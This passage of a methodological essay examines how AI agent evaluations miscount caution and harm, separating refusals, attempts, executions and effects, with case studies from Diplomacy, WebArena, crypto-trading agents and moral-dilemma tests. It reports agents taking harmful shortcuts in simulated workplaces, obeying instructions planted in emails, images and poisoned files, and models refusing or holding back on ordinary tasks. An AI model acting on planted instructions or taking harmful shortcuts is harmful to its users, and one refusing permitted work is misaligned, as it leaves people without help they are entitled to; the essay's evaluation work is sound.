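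In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in real models. They placed 21 models in simulated workplaces where nobody asked for anything harmful, but a harmful shortcut was available. For each run, a model judge recorded whether the agent completed the task, whether it took the risky action, and whether it considered that action in its reasoning. People checked 60 runs and agreed with the judge at least 95 percent of the time on each measure.

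The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, looked the safest in its family because it took the risky action in 16.6 percent of runs, while most of the larger models exceeded 20 percent. But the rate was 21.0 percent among the runs it completed, so it must have left at least a fifth of its runs unfinished. Chen and colleagues suggest that weak models look safe because they often fail to take any meaningful action.

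They then looked only at runs where the agent had actually solved the problem it was given, and the apparent link between small size and safety reversed. The share of these runs with a risky action was high for the small models, peaked at around 1.7 billion parameters and then fell as the models grew.

Recording whether an agent considered a risky action helps to identify restraint. Claude 4.5 took the risky action in 10.7 percent of runs, the lowest rate of all 21 models, although it considered doing so relatively often. Chen and colleagues read 20 runs from across the study in which an agent considered the risky action but did not take it. In 11 the agent put safety first, in 5 it recognized that it lacked permission, and in 4 it reconsidered its earlier steps. None was a failed attempt, though 20 runs are too few to rule such cases out. The definitions also do not make clear how the judge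 should classify a harmful tool call that the harness could not parse. If the judge counted it only as "considered", a failed attempt would be mistaken for restraint.

Other safety tests raise the same suspicion. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models that produced better travel plans, articles and code also carried out more harmful actions under attack. The paper concludes that more capable models are more likely to engage in harm. That may be true, but the same result would appear if all the models attempted harmful actions equally often and the weaker ones failed more often.

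*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tests coding agents that control robot arms, provides more direct evidence because it counts refusals separately. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run, so refusals cannot explain why GPT-6 Astra's attack success rate was 72 percent at low reasoning effort and 75 percent at medium, but 94 percent at high. Some attacks used instructions planted in emails or other material, which an agent could have ignored without refusing its task. But when the user's own request was harmful, an agent that neither refused nor succeeded most likely tried and failed.

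### Counting attempts, executions and effects

Evaluators can avoid these errors by reporting attempted, executed and effective actions separately. An action is attempted if the raw output contains a command or a clear commitment to take it, even if the parser could not read the output. It is executed if the harness passed it on and the environment reported it as done, and effective if it changed the environment as intended. Refusals also need their own count, because a run with no attempted action may contain a refusal, a crash or nothing at all.

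| Case | Refused | Attempted | Executed | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent declines to change a non-refundable ticket | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent returns an empty reply to the same request | No | No | No | No |
| Model B's unreadable order to delete files | No | Yes | No | No |
| Valid request rejected by one of Im's gates | No | Yes | No | No |
| New entry in MedAgentBench | No | Yes | Yes | No |

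A score based only on the final state would treat all five cases alike.

Even a company that cares only about harm to its customers should look at Model B's 60 attempts as well as its 27 effective deletions, because an update to the parser could turn many of the failed attempts into deletions.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) generally counts an action as unsafe only if it produces a concrete harmful outcome. An agent that opens a phishing site but submits no personal information is therefore counted as safe. This rule makes judging more consistent, and the benchmark's automatic judge agreed closely with people on most of the tasks. But the rule would also count an agent as safe if it tried to submit the information and failed.

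*MMSkillRisk* (2026) plants harmful instructions in images that agents read, and it comes closer to a full set of counts. One measure requires evidence, such as a structured tool call, that the agent submitted a dangerous operation. A second includes explicit commitments and attempts to follow an instruction in an image, and a third records whether the agent completed its legitimate task.

Each rate also needs a suitable denominator. An agent that gets lost before it reaches a planted instruction has not resisted it. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, removes such runs:

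attack success rate = attacked runs / (all runs − runs that never reached the attack)

Suppose a weak agent reaches the attack in 40 of 100 runs and gives in to it in 20 of them. Its rate is 50 percent by this formula, but 20 percent if the evaluator divides by all 100 runs. *SkillHarm* (2026) makes a similar correction by calculating a second rate for only the runs in which the agent opened the poisoned file. It also reports explicit refusals separately.

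*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports attack success among runs in which the agent completed its original task. This excludes runs in which the agent was incapable, but it can also exclude runs in which it was cautious. An agent that notices an attack and stops work has not completed its task, so the rate leaves out its best behaviour. It is better to count only runs in which the agent reached the attack, because that doesn't depend on how the agent responded.

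## Prompts and limits that make a model act more cautiously

When a prompt or limit makes a model act more cautiously, the log matches the raw output, so the best evidence comes from studies that changed the prompt and kept the same model.

### Hold orders in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers. On each turn every player writes an order for each unit, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can move, support another unit, carry an army across water or hold its position. The first player to control 18 supply centres wins. Players negotiate before they write their orders, but they don't have to keep their promises.

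Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without special training. Many models, especially small ones, gave hold orders more than half the time. Duffy and colleagues considered these holds wasteful and revised the prompt three times to reduce them.

| Prompt | What it added | Mistral-Small's hold rate |
|---|---|---|
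| Baseline | – | 58.9% |
| V1 | A list of priorities, with support for the player's own attacks first | 45.8% |
| V2 | Claims that nearly every hold wastes a turn and that even failed moves help | 40.8% |
| V3 | Absolute language against holding, a required target for captures and more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

Another small model, Devstral-Small, won 3 of 10 games as France with the baseline prompt and 9 of 10 with V3. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 2 percent of the time. The frequent holds under the baseline prompt are therefore poor evidence that small models are passive by nature.

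The model may not have chosen all of the holds. If a model takes more than 30 seconds, writes malformed output or gives an invalid order, the harness retries and then enters a hold. In the study's benchmark games, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of orders, depending on the model. Duffy and colleagues give one hold rate for each prompt and do not separate the holds the model chose from those the harness entered, so the 58.9 percent may include some of the harness's holds.

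The new prompts also made orders more accurate, which affects the comparison between prompts. Mistral-Small's success with support orders rose by 18 percent under V3. Fewer invalid orders would mean fewer substituted holds, even if the model chose to hold just as often. If the harness substituted holds for 14 percent of all orders under the baseline prompt and for none under V3, chosen holds would have fallen from 44.9 to 24.1 percent, a drop of 20.8 points instead of 34.8. Most of the change would still come from the model's choices. But fewer substitutions could explain the whole 5-point drop from V1 to V2, and even the 13.1-point drop from the baseline to V1. These bounds are rough, because the rejection rates come from other games and may leave out late or malformed replies.

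V3 discourages holding, so its 24.1 percent hold rate is no better a measure of Mistral-Small's natural caution than the baseline's 58.9 percent. The V3 prompt includes the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and requires the player to name at least one centre it will capture, although a hold can be a good order in Diplomacy, for example when a unit has to defend a centre. Duffy and colleagues describe the baseline as minimal instruction that avoids biasing the models, but the baseline prompts they print also instruct players to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds. If the series began with those prompts, Mistral-Small held on most of its orders despite that instruction.

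How the harness described the game also affected play. It listed each unit's possible moves within a long account of the unit's surroundings. When Duffy and colleagues replayed single turns with Devstral-Small, repeating the moves in a short separate list raised the share of orders that succeeded. Leaving out the record of earlier orders also helped, and the researchers had noticed that past orders influenced models' new ones. These experiments measured successful orders, not holds, but a model that can't find its legal moves in the text has few options except to hold, and one shown a long run of its own holds may continue it.

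Negotiation may also restrain models. Duffy and colleagues suspected that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Models scored from about 29 to 41 points, and o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points in games with negotiation and 3.1 points in games without it. This fits their explanation, but removing negotiation may instead have hurt Kimi-K2.

### An instruction to stop when a task looks impossible

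WebArena, the test of agents that use websites, includes some tasks that are impossible to complete. *WebArena* (2023) reports the following success rates, in percent, for two models that reasoned step by step, with and without a hint telling them to stop if they believed a task was unachievable.

| Model | Hint | All tasks | Achievable tasks | Unachievable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 11.70 | 8.63 | 77.78 |
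| GPT-4 | No | 14.41 | 13.02 | 44.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 8.75 | 6.44 | 58.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 6.16 | 6.06 | 8.33 |

The hint helped GPT-4 recognize impossible tasks but lowered its success on the rest, most likely because it gave up on tasks it could have finished. The percentages imply that about 4.4 percent of the tasks were impossible. In 1,000 tasks with that mix, GPT-4 with the hint would correctly stop on about 15 more tasks but complete about 42 fewer. An evaluator who ran only the version with the hint would have seen an agent that gives up too easily.

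With the hint, GPT-3.5 did slightly better on achievable tasks and much better on unachievable ones, so correcting for the hint using GPT-4's results would be wrong for GPT-3.5. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) lists similar overall results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.87 percent with the hint and 6.36 percent without. But its figures for achievable tasks match WebArena's to the second decimal place, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

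Web agents have improved a lot since then, so the hint might affect current models differently. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), five coding-agent configurations succeeded in 867 of 1,500 runs. Only 92 of the 633 failures reached the 50-step limit. In some failed runs, agents prepared a record without saving it, or wrote an answer when they should have updated a page. Counting early stops would make such an agent look hesitant, although it may have treated the task as finished.

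### Fees, floors and memory in a trading prompt

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which 3,505 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. All the agents ran the same Qwen model. About every five minutes, each agent had to buy, sell or observe (do nothing). A trade cost 2.3 percent in fees. Users set their agent's trading activity on a scale from 1 to 5, along with preferences for risk, trade size, holding style and diversification.

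Barton and colleagues revised the prompt 24 times before the launch. One version gave a minimum percentage of turns on which agents at each activity level should observe. The researchers meant these minimums as loose guidance, but the agents treated them as targets. Agents at level 5, the most active setting, traded on 8.3 percent of turns, compared with 10.7 percent at level 3 and 12.9 percent at level 4. After the researchers replaced the percentages with comparative wording, trading rose with the activity level again. Treating the minimums as targets would explain why agents traded too little, but not why level 5 agents traded less than level 3 agents, since level 5 presumably had the lowest minimum. Something else in the prompt may have contributed.

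The position of a sentence mattered too. Agents mentioned fees in 3 percent of their reasoning when the statement that every trade costs 2.3 percent was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74 percent when it was in the first. Some agents saw a promising price move and declined to trade because of the cost. Buying and later selling costs about 4.5 percent of the money, so the price has to rise by about 4.8 percent for the trader to break even, but these tokens typically moved by 10 to 50 percent in a day. When Barton and colleagues put the fee next to that range, the share of observations that a model judge attributed mainly to fees fell from 32.5 percent to below 10 percent.

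That result shows that agents gave different reasons for observing, but not how much more they traded. The version that moved the fee sentence also introduced the observation floors, so the trading rate that followed can't be attributed to either change alone. Barton and colleagues studied a fee, but a visible limit on steps or tool calls might discourage action in a similar way. An evaluator could test this by hiding the limit from the model while still enforcing it.

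Instructions that permit action can come too late in a prompt. In one study of trading agents, users could give an agent a high-priority instruction meant to override the normal pace of trading. The prompt originally placed these overrides after the pacing rules, which still blocked action in 68.6 percent of observations. The researchers fixed this by putting the conditions for skipping the pacing rules ahead of the rules.

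The agents' memory could also keep them passive. Each prompt listed the agent's recent decisions, and a run of decisions to observe could lead to more of the same. Some agents cited the number of turns since their last trade as though it were a market signal. Barton and colleagues filtered the memory and told agents that past decisions were context, not precedent. They report less of this reasoning in the samples they read, but don't say how often it occurred.

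Even the final prompt encouraged caution by listing checks to make before any trade and telling the agent to observe if any check failed. That prompt stayed fixed for all 21 days, while trading by one model in one harness ranged from 2.8 percent of turns at the lowest activity setting to 16.8 percent at the highest. The difference between settings was deliberate.

### Questions where "no" means doing nothing

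Many tests of moral judgement ask yes-or-no questions, and the wording determines whether "no" means not acting. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. A typical language model answers "no" to both, although the second "no" means leaving the call.

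The example illustrates a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models recommended inaction more often than the people did, a tendency known as omission bias. Most models also leaned towards "no" however the question was worded, while the people did not.

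Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Lee and colleagues count answering "no" to both as omission bias, which means doing nothing each time, with opposite results for the deer. The rate ranged from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini was also inconsistent in another 22.7 percent of pairs, where it chose to act both times.

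A preference for inaction and a preference for the word "no" lead to the same answers about the deer, but the roommate questions can be used to distinguish them.

| What the model prefers | Leave the call? | Stay on the call? | Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | No | Yes | No | No |
| The word "no" | No | No | No | No |
| Helping the roommate and ending the deer's suffering | Yes | No | Yes | No |

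Lee and colleagues conclude that omission bias is not just an artefact of wording. Their design doesn't fully support this, because "no" means inaction in both versions of every pair, so the rates may partly reflect a preference for that word. A separate study, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models leaned towards "no" whether it expressed agreement or disagreement. Turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question in English raised the number of answers equivalent to B by 31 to 203 percent, though in an earlier generation of models.

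The choice of scenarios also affected the omission rate. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five different moral philosophers. The average rate across the eight models was about 30 percent on these dilemmas and 12 percent on the ones they left out. Instructions to reason step by step or state a moral principle before answering lowered the average, while instructions to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised it. The instructions that lowered the rate also made models choose action in both versions of a dilemma more often, so they did more than remove a bias.

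Small changes in wording can also turn answers into refusals. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an earlier study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The original prompt contained the problem's name but no description of it, the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. He compared this prompt with three variants, and did the same for the footbridge problem, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone into its path.

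| Prompt | GPT-4o, trolley: yes | GPT-4o, trolley: refusal or no clear answer | o3-mini, footbridge: yes | o3-mini, footbridge: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 69% | 2% | 86% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 72% | 2% | 52% |
| Full description of the scenario | 100% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 1% or less | 53% | 0% |

The original prompt would make GPT-4o look unwilling to take a position, and o3-mini even more so. Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's refusals to the request for personal advice. That can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o answered yes every time to a version that kept the "Should I" question and changed only the opening sentence, to describe the dilemma in full. GPT-4o seems to have refused only when the prompt both asked for advice and named a famous dilemma without describing it.

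Changing the order of the options made little difference to GPT-4o but moved o3-mini from refusing to answering "no". Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand.

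Forcing a model to choose can hide its caution as well as provoke it. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave models dilemmas written for people. When a model declined because it had no moral preferences, they prompted it again to pick one of the options. The model did produce the second reply, but a record of that reply alone would leave out the earlier abstention.

### Does a model have a true level of caution?

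All this variation suggests an argument that measuring a model's caution makes no sense:

1. How often a model holds back depends on the prompt.
2. To identify one rate as the model's own, an evaluator would need a neutral prompt, which pushes the model neither towards acting nor towards waiting.
3. No prompt is neutral.
4. Therefore no rate is the model's own, and no test can distort it.

The first premise is well supported, but some answers don't vary with the prompt. GPT-4o did not endorse pushing the person off the footbridge under any of Himmelreich's four prompts, and o3-mini always endorsed pulling the lever. Evaluators can reasonably attribute such stable answers to the model rather than the prompt.

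The third premise is hard to reject because every prompt has to name the options and put them in some order, and a prompt that doesn't say when to wait leaves the model to guess. Even prompts that researchers intend as neutral turn out not to be. The minimal Diplomacy prompt included a warning against holds, and Himmelreich's "neutral" version changed the question, because an action can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o-mini called pushing the person permissible 92 percent of the time, but when asked whether to push, it said yes at most 7 percent of the time.

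The second premise is the weak one. Even if a model has no single level of caution independent of the prompt, evaluators can compare models under the same prompts and report how each responds to a change. Lee and colleagues' models ranged from 6.3 to 55.0 percent on the same questions, and that difference does not depend on the questions being neutral. In another of Cheung and colleagues' studies, the version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and "no", while the version without that training did not, which suggests a cause in the model's training. Comparing models under a single prompt is still risky, because the gap between them can change with the wording. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were 86 points apart on the original trolley prompt and 1 point apart when asked what was permissible.

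The conclusion is also too strong, because a recording artefact is an error under any prompt. In the Diplomacy games, it would be wrong to count a substituted hold as the model's choice under either the baseline prompt or V3.

Induced caution has to be judged against a standard, and the conditions of intended use can provide one without a neutral prompt. Users who set their trading agents to level 5 wanted more trading than users who chose level 3, so the floors made the level 5 agents too cautious by their users' own standard.

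Whether the WebArena hint makes GPT-4 too cautious depends on u, the share of tasks that are unachievable. GPT-4 succeeds on 8.63(1 − u) + 77.78u percent of tasks with the hint and 13.02(1 − u) + 44.44u percent without it. The two rates are equal when u is about 11.6 percent. The hint therefore made GPT-4 too cautious for WebArena, where about 4.4 percent of tasks were unachievable, but it would have helped a company if more than 11.6 percent of its customers' requests were unachievable. This assumes that the success rates on achievable and unachievable tasks stay the same and that all failures are equally bad.

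An evaluator who knows the intended uses can also estimate how much caution a test added. If a share wᵢ of the intended use involves prompt i, and the model holds back at a rate cᵢ under that prompt, the caution induced by the test is

c_test − Σ wᵢcᵢ

Suppose a model holds back on 30 percent of turns in a test. A company will use one prompt for 80 percent of its work and a stricter prompt for the rest. The model holds back on 10 percent of turns under the first prompt and 20 percent under the stricter one. The expected rate in use is therefore 12 percent, so the test added 18 percentage points.

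The developer of a general-purpose model can't know all its customers' prompts, so it may only be able to report rates for several typical uses. A company that knows its exact prompt only has to test that one, but the result may change over time. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt on 5 March 2026 and again nine days later, using the same version of the model. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30 to 14 percent. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters but could not confirm it, because he had not saved the code that OpenAI returns to identify the server's configuration.

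## Checking stored outputs for artefacts

An evaluator who suspects a recording artefact can check the stored outputs without running the model again, as long as the harness kept what the model wrote. Reading them takes little effort, and because they don't change, two people who disagree about a turn can settle it by rereading the text. These checks can find recording artefacts, but they give only weak evidence of induced caution, because stored outputs show only how the model behaved under the prompt it received.

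### What the log must hold

| What to store for each turn | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the list of tools | Missing prices or tools; an instruction that favours waiting |
| Raw output, before any trimming or repair | An order in a form the parser could not read; a tool call left in the text field |
| Stop reason and any server error | A cut-off reply, a blocked exchange or a rejected request |
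| Parser result, and the rule that produced it | A misread order; an action the model never chose |
| Every retry, with its own output | An order to buy that became "hold" on the third attempt |
| Fallback flag, with the reason | A hold that came from the harness |
| Executed action | An order that the controller rejected or changed |
| Environment's reply and the state afterwards | An order that the environment accepted and ignored |

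It also helps to record which server and model version produced each output. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton-led project that runs many agent benchmarks in a common harness, reports that Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model without changing the name. It also reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, could by default use more heavily compressed copies of a model for some calls than for others. If a model seems to grow more cautious halfway through a test, the evaluator needs to know whether the model changed.

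Logs should have a separate field for server errors because agents often don't report them. When an agent hits a provider's rate limit and neither retries nor reports the error, the harness finds no valid answer and marks the run wrong. If the error is logged, anyone can later separate these runs from the rest.

Publishing the log lets outsiders repeat the checks. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of model judges with about 129,000 calls, released the retries for each item, the parse failures, and an identifier and response time for each call. It also lists how many verdicts remained for each judge in each condition after exclusions. Qu and Chen's separate record of decisions and trades serves the same purpose for a trading benchmark.

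### Counting turns from output to effect

The first check is to count how many turns get through each stage between the model and the environment. The counts take minutes to produce and show where to look next. The table reuses the totals from the earlier example of 1,000 turns, but without the assumption that every unreadable output was an attempt to act. The setting is a trading test where the model could have traded on every turn, and the figures for the later stages are invented.

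| Stage | Turns that got this far | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| The server returned a complete output | 1,000 | – |
| The parser found an action | 820 | 180 were unreadable, and the harness substituted a hold |
| The action was a trade | 720 | The model chose to hold on 100 |
| The controller accepted the order | 690 | The controller rejected 30 as illegal |
| The environment reported a trade | 690 | – |
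| The position changed as ordered | 684 | 6 trades had no effect |

Someone who looked only at the portfolio would see no change on 316 turns, although the model wrote "hold" on only 100 of them.

These counts should be broken down by model, task and prompt, because a low overall failure rate can hide a high rate for one of them. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), most model judges rarely produced unreadable output, but gpt-oss-20b did so on more than 20 percent of prompts. A model from the Chinese company Meituan had a high failure rate in every language when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

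The same study found that some models returned valid JSON with nothing useful in it. The parser accepted these outputs, so a count of parse failures misses them. In a trading test, an empty list of orders may be a deliberate decision to hold, or it may come from a model that filled in the template and stopped. Empty outputs should therefore be counted separately in the table, and someone should read a few of them.

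### Reading a sample blind

Counts show where the losses occur, but people have to read outputs to learn what the model meant. A random sample is usually enough. The evaluator draws one sample from the failed turns and another from the turns where the harness recorded that the model chose a passive action. The second sample matters because a loose parser can find the word "hold" in "I see no reason to hold any longer" and miss the order that follows.

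The readers should not know which model wrote an output or how the parser classified it. A reader who expects a model to be timid will tend to read an ambiguous reply as timid, and one who knows the parser recorded a hold will tend to read the reply as a hold. Hiding the model's identity takes some care because models sometimes name themselves in their replies. The sample should also include some turns on which the model clearly traded, so that readers don't assume every output is a failure or a hold.

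Readers need to see the prompt as well as the output, because an answer like "stay with option two" can't be interpreted without the options. For each output, they record whether the model chose to act, chose a passive action, refused, abstained or made no decision, or they use the label "cannot tell". If the model chose to act, they also record the action. Two people should label at least part of the sample independently. If they often disagree, the categories are probably too vague, and a precise percentage would be misleading.

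If failure rates differ greatly between models, the evaluator should draw a separate sample for each. Otherwise most of the sampled outputs will come from the model with the worst formatting, and the evaluator will learn little about the others.

A language model can sort a larger set of stored outputs first, but it will make mistakes. The most accurate judge in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) matched human labels 90.9 percent of the time.

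### Parsing everything again

An evaluator can read only dozens of outputs by hand, but can run a second parser on all of them. This parser should be more tolerant than the first, accepting for example an order inside a code block or a sentence such as "I'll buy 200 shares". A mistake does little harm because the parser only produces labels for comparison and doesn't execute anything. The blind reading comes first so that the evaluator can use the human labels to test the new parser.

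Tolerant parsers typically err by finding an action where the model chose none. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on basic arithmetic and measured this error for each of their parser's rules. The parser first looks for an answer in the box that the prompt asked for, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", then in code blocks. If all of these fail, it takes a number from the last lines of the reply. They checked 500 responses by hand.

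| Rule | Share of responses it handled | Wrong extractions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a box | 68.4% | 0.3% |
| Phrase such as "the answer is" | 22.3% | 1.8% |
| Block of code | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Last lines of the reply | 4.2% | 8.7% |

The last rule handled 4.2 percent of responses but produced roughly a third of the wrong extractions. Its 8.7 percent error rate is uncertain, since 4.2 percent of 500 is only 21 responses, and about two of those were errors. Srivastava and colleagues report that the whole parser succeeded 98.7 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the success rates they list for the four rules. Those average about 92 percent when weighted by the share of responses each rule handled.

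To check whether a second parser reports actions that aren't in the outputs, an evaluator can run it on outputs that readers have already marked as containing no decision. Any action it reports there is false. The evaluator can also compare the two parsers on the outputs that both could parse, and have someone read each output on which they disagree. If the evaluator adjusted the parser's rules using one set of outputs, the test should use a different set, because the parser will do well on the outputs used to adjust it.

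Suppose the second parser recovers 150 of the 180 failed turns in the trading example, and reads 143 as trades and 7 as holds. If all these readings are correct, the model chose to hold on between 107 and 137 turns, depending on the 30 outputs that remain unreadable. If 13 of the 150 readings are wrong, which is about the error rate of the last-line rule, the range widens to 100 to 150. This is still much narrower than the original range of 100 to 280.

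### Comparing the plan with the record

Many outputs contain some reasoning before the final action. Comparing the reasoning with the action can reveal faults that comparing the two parsers' results would miss, because both parsers may read the last line correctly.

If the reasoning ends with a decision to sell but the log contains a hold, the next step is to check the final line of the output. If that line contains a sell order, the harness lost the order and the hold is a recording artefact. If it contains a clear "hold", the log matches the raw output. The model may have changed its mind or made a slip, but either way the turn counts as a chosen hold. The retries are still worth checking in that case, because the model may have switched to "hold" after the parser rejected its first order.

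The comparison can also reveal caution that was recorded as error. AssistantBench tests how well agents look up information on the web, and its instructions are to return an empty reply if they can't find the answer. The software around the agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gave a conflicting instruction to return some text and set a field called "success" to false. Claude Opus 4 followed the second instruction and explained what information was missing. The benchmark scored the explanation as a wrong answer, even though the model had abstained.

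This check isn't always possible, because some providers don't return the model's reasoning and some models write none. The comparison only requires evidence of what the model was trying to order, and a stated plan is good evidence of that, even though it may not be the real cause of the action.

### From failures to an estimate

In the trading test, 820 turns were readable, 100 of them holds, and 180 failed to parse. We can use these counts to limit how often the model meant to hold before reading any of the failed outputs. The rate is between 10 percent (100 of 1,000), if none of the failures was an attempt to hold, and 28 percent (280 of 1,000), if all of them were.

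In general, with N turns, a readable passive actions and F failures, the intended passive rate lies between

a / N and (a + F) / N

These bounds hold regardless of why the outputs failed or whether the failed turns resemble the others, because each failed turn adds either 0 or 1 to the count of intended passive actions. They do depend on the parser having classified the other 820 turns correctly. If it had misclassified 5 buy orders as holds, the lower bound would drop to 9.5 percent, which is another reason to read a sample of the passive turns.

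The width of the range equals the failure rate, here 18 points. An upper bound of 28 percent is enough to refute a claim that the model holds on half its turns, but the range may be too wide to compare two models. Suppose one model has 100 readable holds and 270 failures in 1,000 turns, and another has 300 readable holds and 35 failures in the same number of turns. Their ranges are 10 to 37 percent and 30 to 33.5 percent, so we can't tell from the counts alone which model holds more often.

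Reading a sample narrows the range. Suppose blind readers go through 60 of the 180 failures, chosen at random, and find that 3 were meant to be holds. Scaling up gives an estimate of 9 holds among the 180:

(100 + 180 × 3/60) / 1,000 = 10.9 percent

By chance, the sample's 3 holds could be more or fewer than its share of the total. A 95 percent interval leaves out totals for which a result this high or this low would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time. If the 180 failures contained only 3 holds, a sample of 60 would include all of them about 3.6 percent of the time. If they contained 22, the sample would include 3 or fewer about 2.7 percent of the time, and with 23 this falls to 2.0 percent. The interval therefore runs from 3 to 22 holds, which puts the intended passive rate between 10.3 and 12.2 percent.

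An hour or two of reading has narrowed an 18-point range to about 2 points. Unlike the bounds, the new interval is valid only if the sample is random and the readers are right about what the model meant. If they can't classify 6 of the 60 outputs, they should count those 6 both ways, which gives estimates from 10.9 to 12.7 percent before allowing for sampling error.

The interval covers only these 1,000 turns. Any estimate of what the model would do in another 1,000 must also include ordinary variation between runs, which adds about 2 points in either direction if the turns are independent. Trading turns seldom are, because one day's position affects the next day's decision.

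Such bounds appear in published work, but some depend on assumptions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often model judges change their verdict after a rewrite. For Gemini Flash, 153 of 735 pairs of verdicts contained malformed output. The paper gives a range of 7.6 to 26.6 percent and argues that the true rate must lie inside it, because each failure can account for at most one changed verdict. This argument supports the upper figure but not the lower one, which was calculated by dropping the 153 failures. Counting them as unchanged would give about 6 percent. The range also leaves out 55 of the 300 test items, which the researchers dropped earlier because of a different parse failure.

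### When failed turns can be left out

Many studies exclude unparseable outputs. In the trading example, this gives a hold rate of 12.2 percent, which is equivalent to assuming that holds were as common among the 180 failures as among the readable turns, or about 22 of them. The blind readers estimated 9, and 22 is the most that their sample allows.

Excluding failures arguably does little harm when they are rare and similar across conditions. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the effect the study measures.

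Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied how irrelevant cues change the scores that model judges give on a scale from 1 to 10. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the average score was 5.84 without a cue. It fell to 4.28 when a note claimed that most reviewers disliked the answer, and to 5.77 when the researchers worsened the answer's tone. Suppose that 3 percent of the scores were missing in each condition. In the worst case for the result, the missing scores would all be 1s without a cue and 10s with one. The note would still lower the average by at least 1.2 points, so excluding them can't explain that effect. The 0.07-point effect of tone could disappear or change direction.

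Even a small share of unreadable outputs can exceed the rate of a rare behaviour, which makes that rate hard to estimate. If 2 percent of a model's outputs are readable refusals and another 3 percent are unreadable, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 2 to 5 percent.

Similar failure rates across conditions help when comparing those conditions, but the passive rate itself can still be wrong. Excluding failed outputs distorts it whenever passive and active outputs fail at different rates.

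Failure rates also often vary too much for this defence to apply. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reported that Llama-3 3B's answers failed to parse 5.2 percent of the time on ARC-Easy and 47.4 percent on MMLU-Pro. Excluding the failures would keep nearly all of the model's answers on ARC-Easy but only about half on MMLU-Pro, so a comparison of its behaviour on the two tests would use very differently selected sets of answers.

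A second round of exclusions can make this worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven models gave 52,500 judgements, of which 94.2 percent were readable. The smallest model's output was unreadable 23 percent of the time. The analysis excluded items with fewer than three readable ratings. In one setting, this left that model with only 79 of 150 items from one test and 52 of 100 from another, although the study as a whole kept 96 percent of its item-setting combinations. To check how much the unreadable ratings mattered, the researchers recalculated each model's error rate with those ratings counted as positive, counted as negative, and left out. The choice changed the rate by less than 2 percentage points for five models and by at most 6.1 points for the other two. This check takes only a few lines of code in any study that excludes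 unreadable outputs.

Srivastava and colleagues defend leaving unparsed responses out of their accuracy figures on different grounds. They examined the 1.3 percent of responses that their parser could not read and concluded that these were "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations". In 47 percent of the failures the model gave several contradictory answers, in 31 percent it gave an answer somewhere in thousands of tokens without clearly marking it, and in 22 percent it produced something like endless repetition of one character.

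This argument supports the opposite conclusion. If the model is at fault, an accuracy score should count the failure against it, because leaving the response out makes the model look better than it is. The diagnosis is also doubtful for the buried answers, since a person who read far enough would find them. None of the three descriptions suggests that the model held back, so it would be wrong to record these responses as abstentions, whatever caused the failure.

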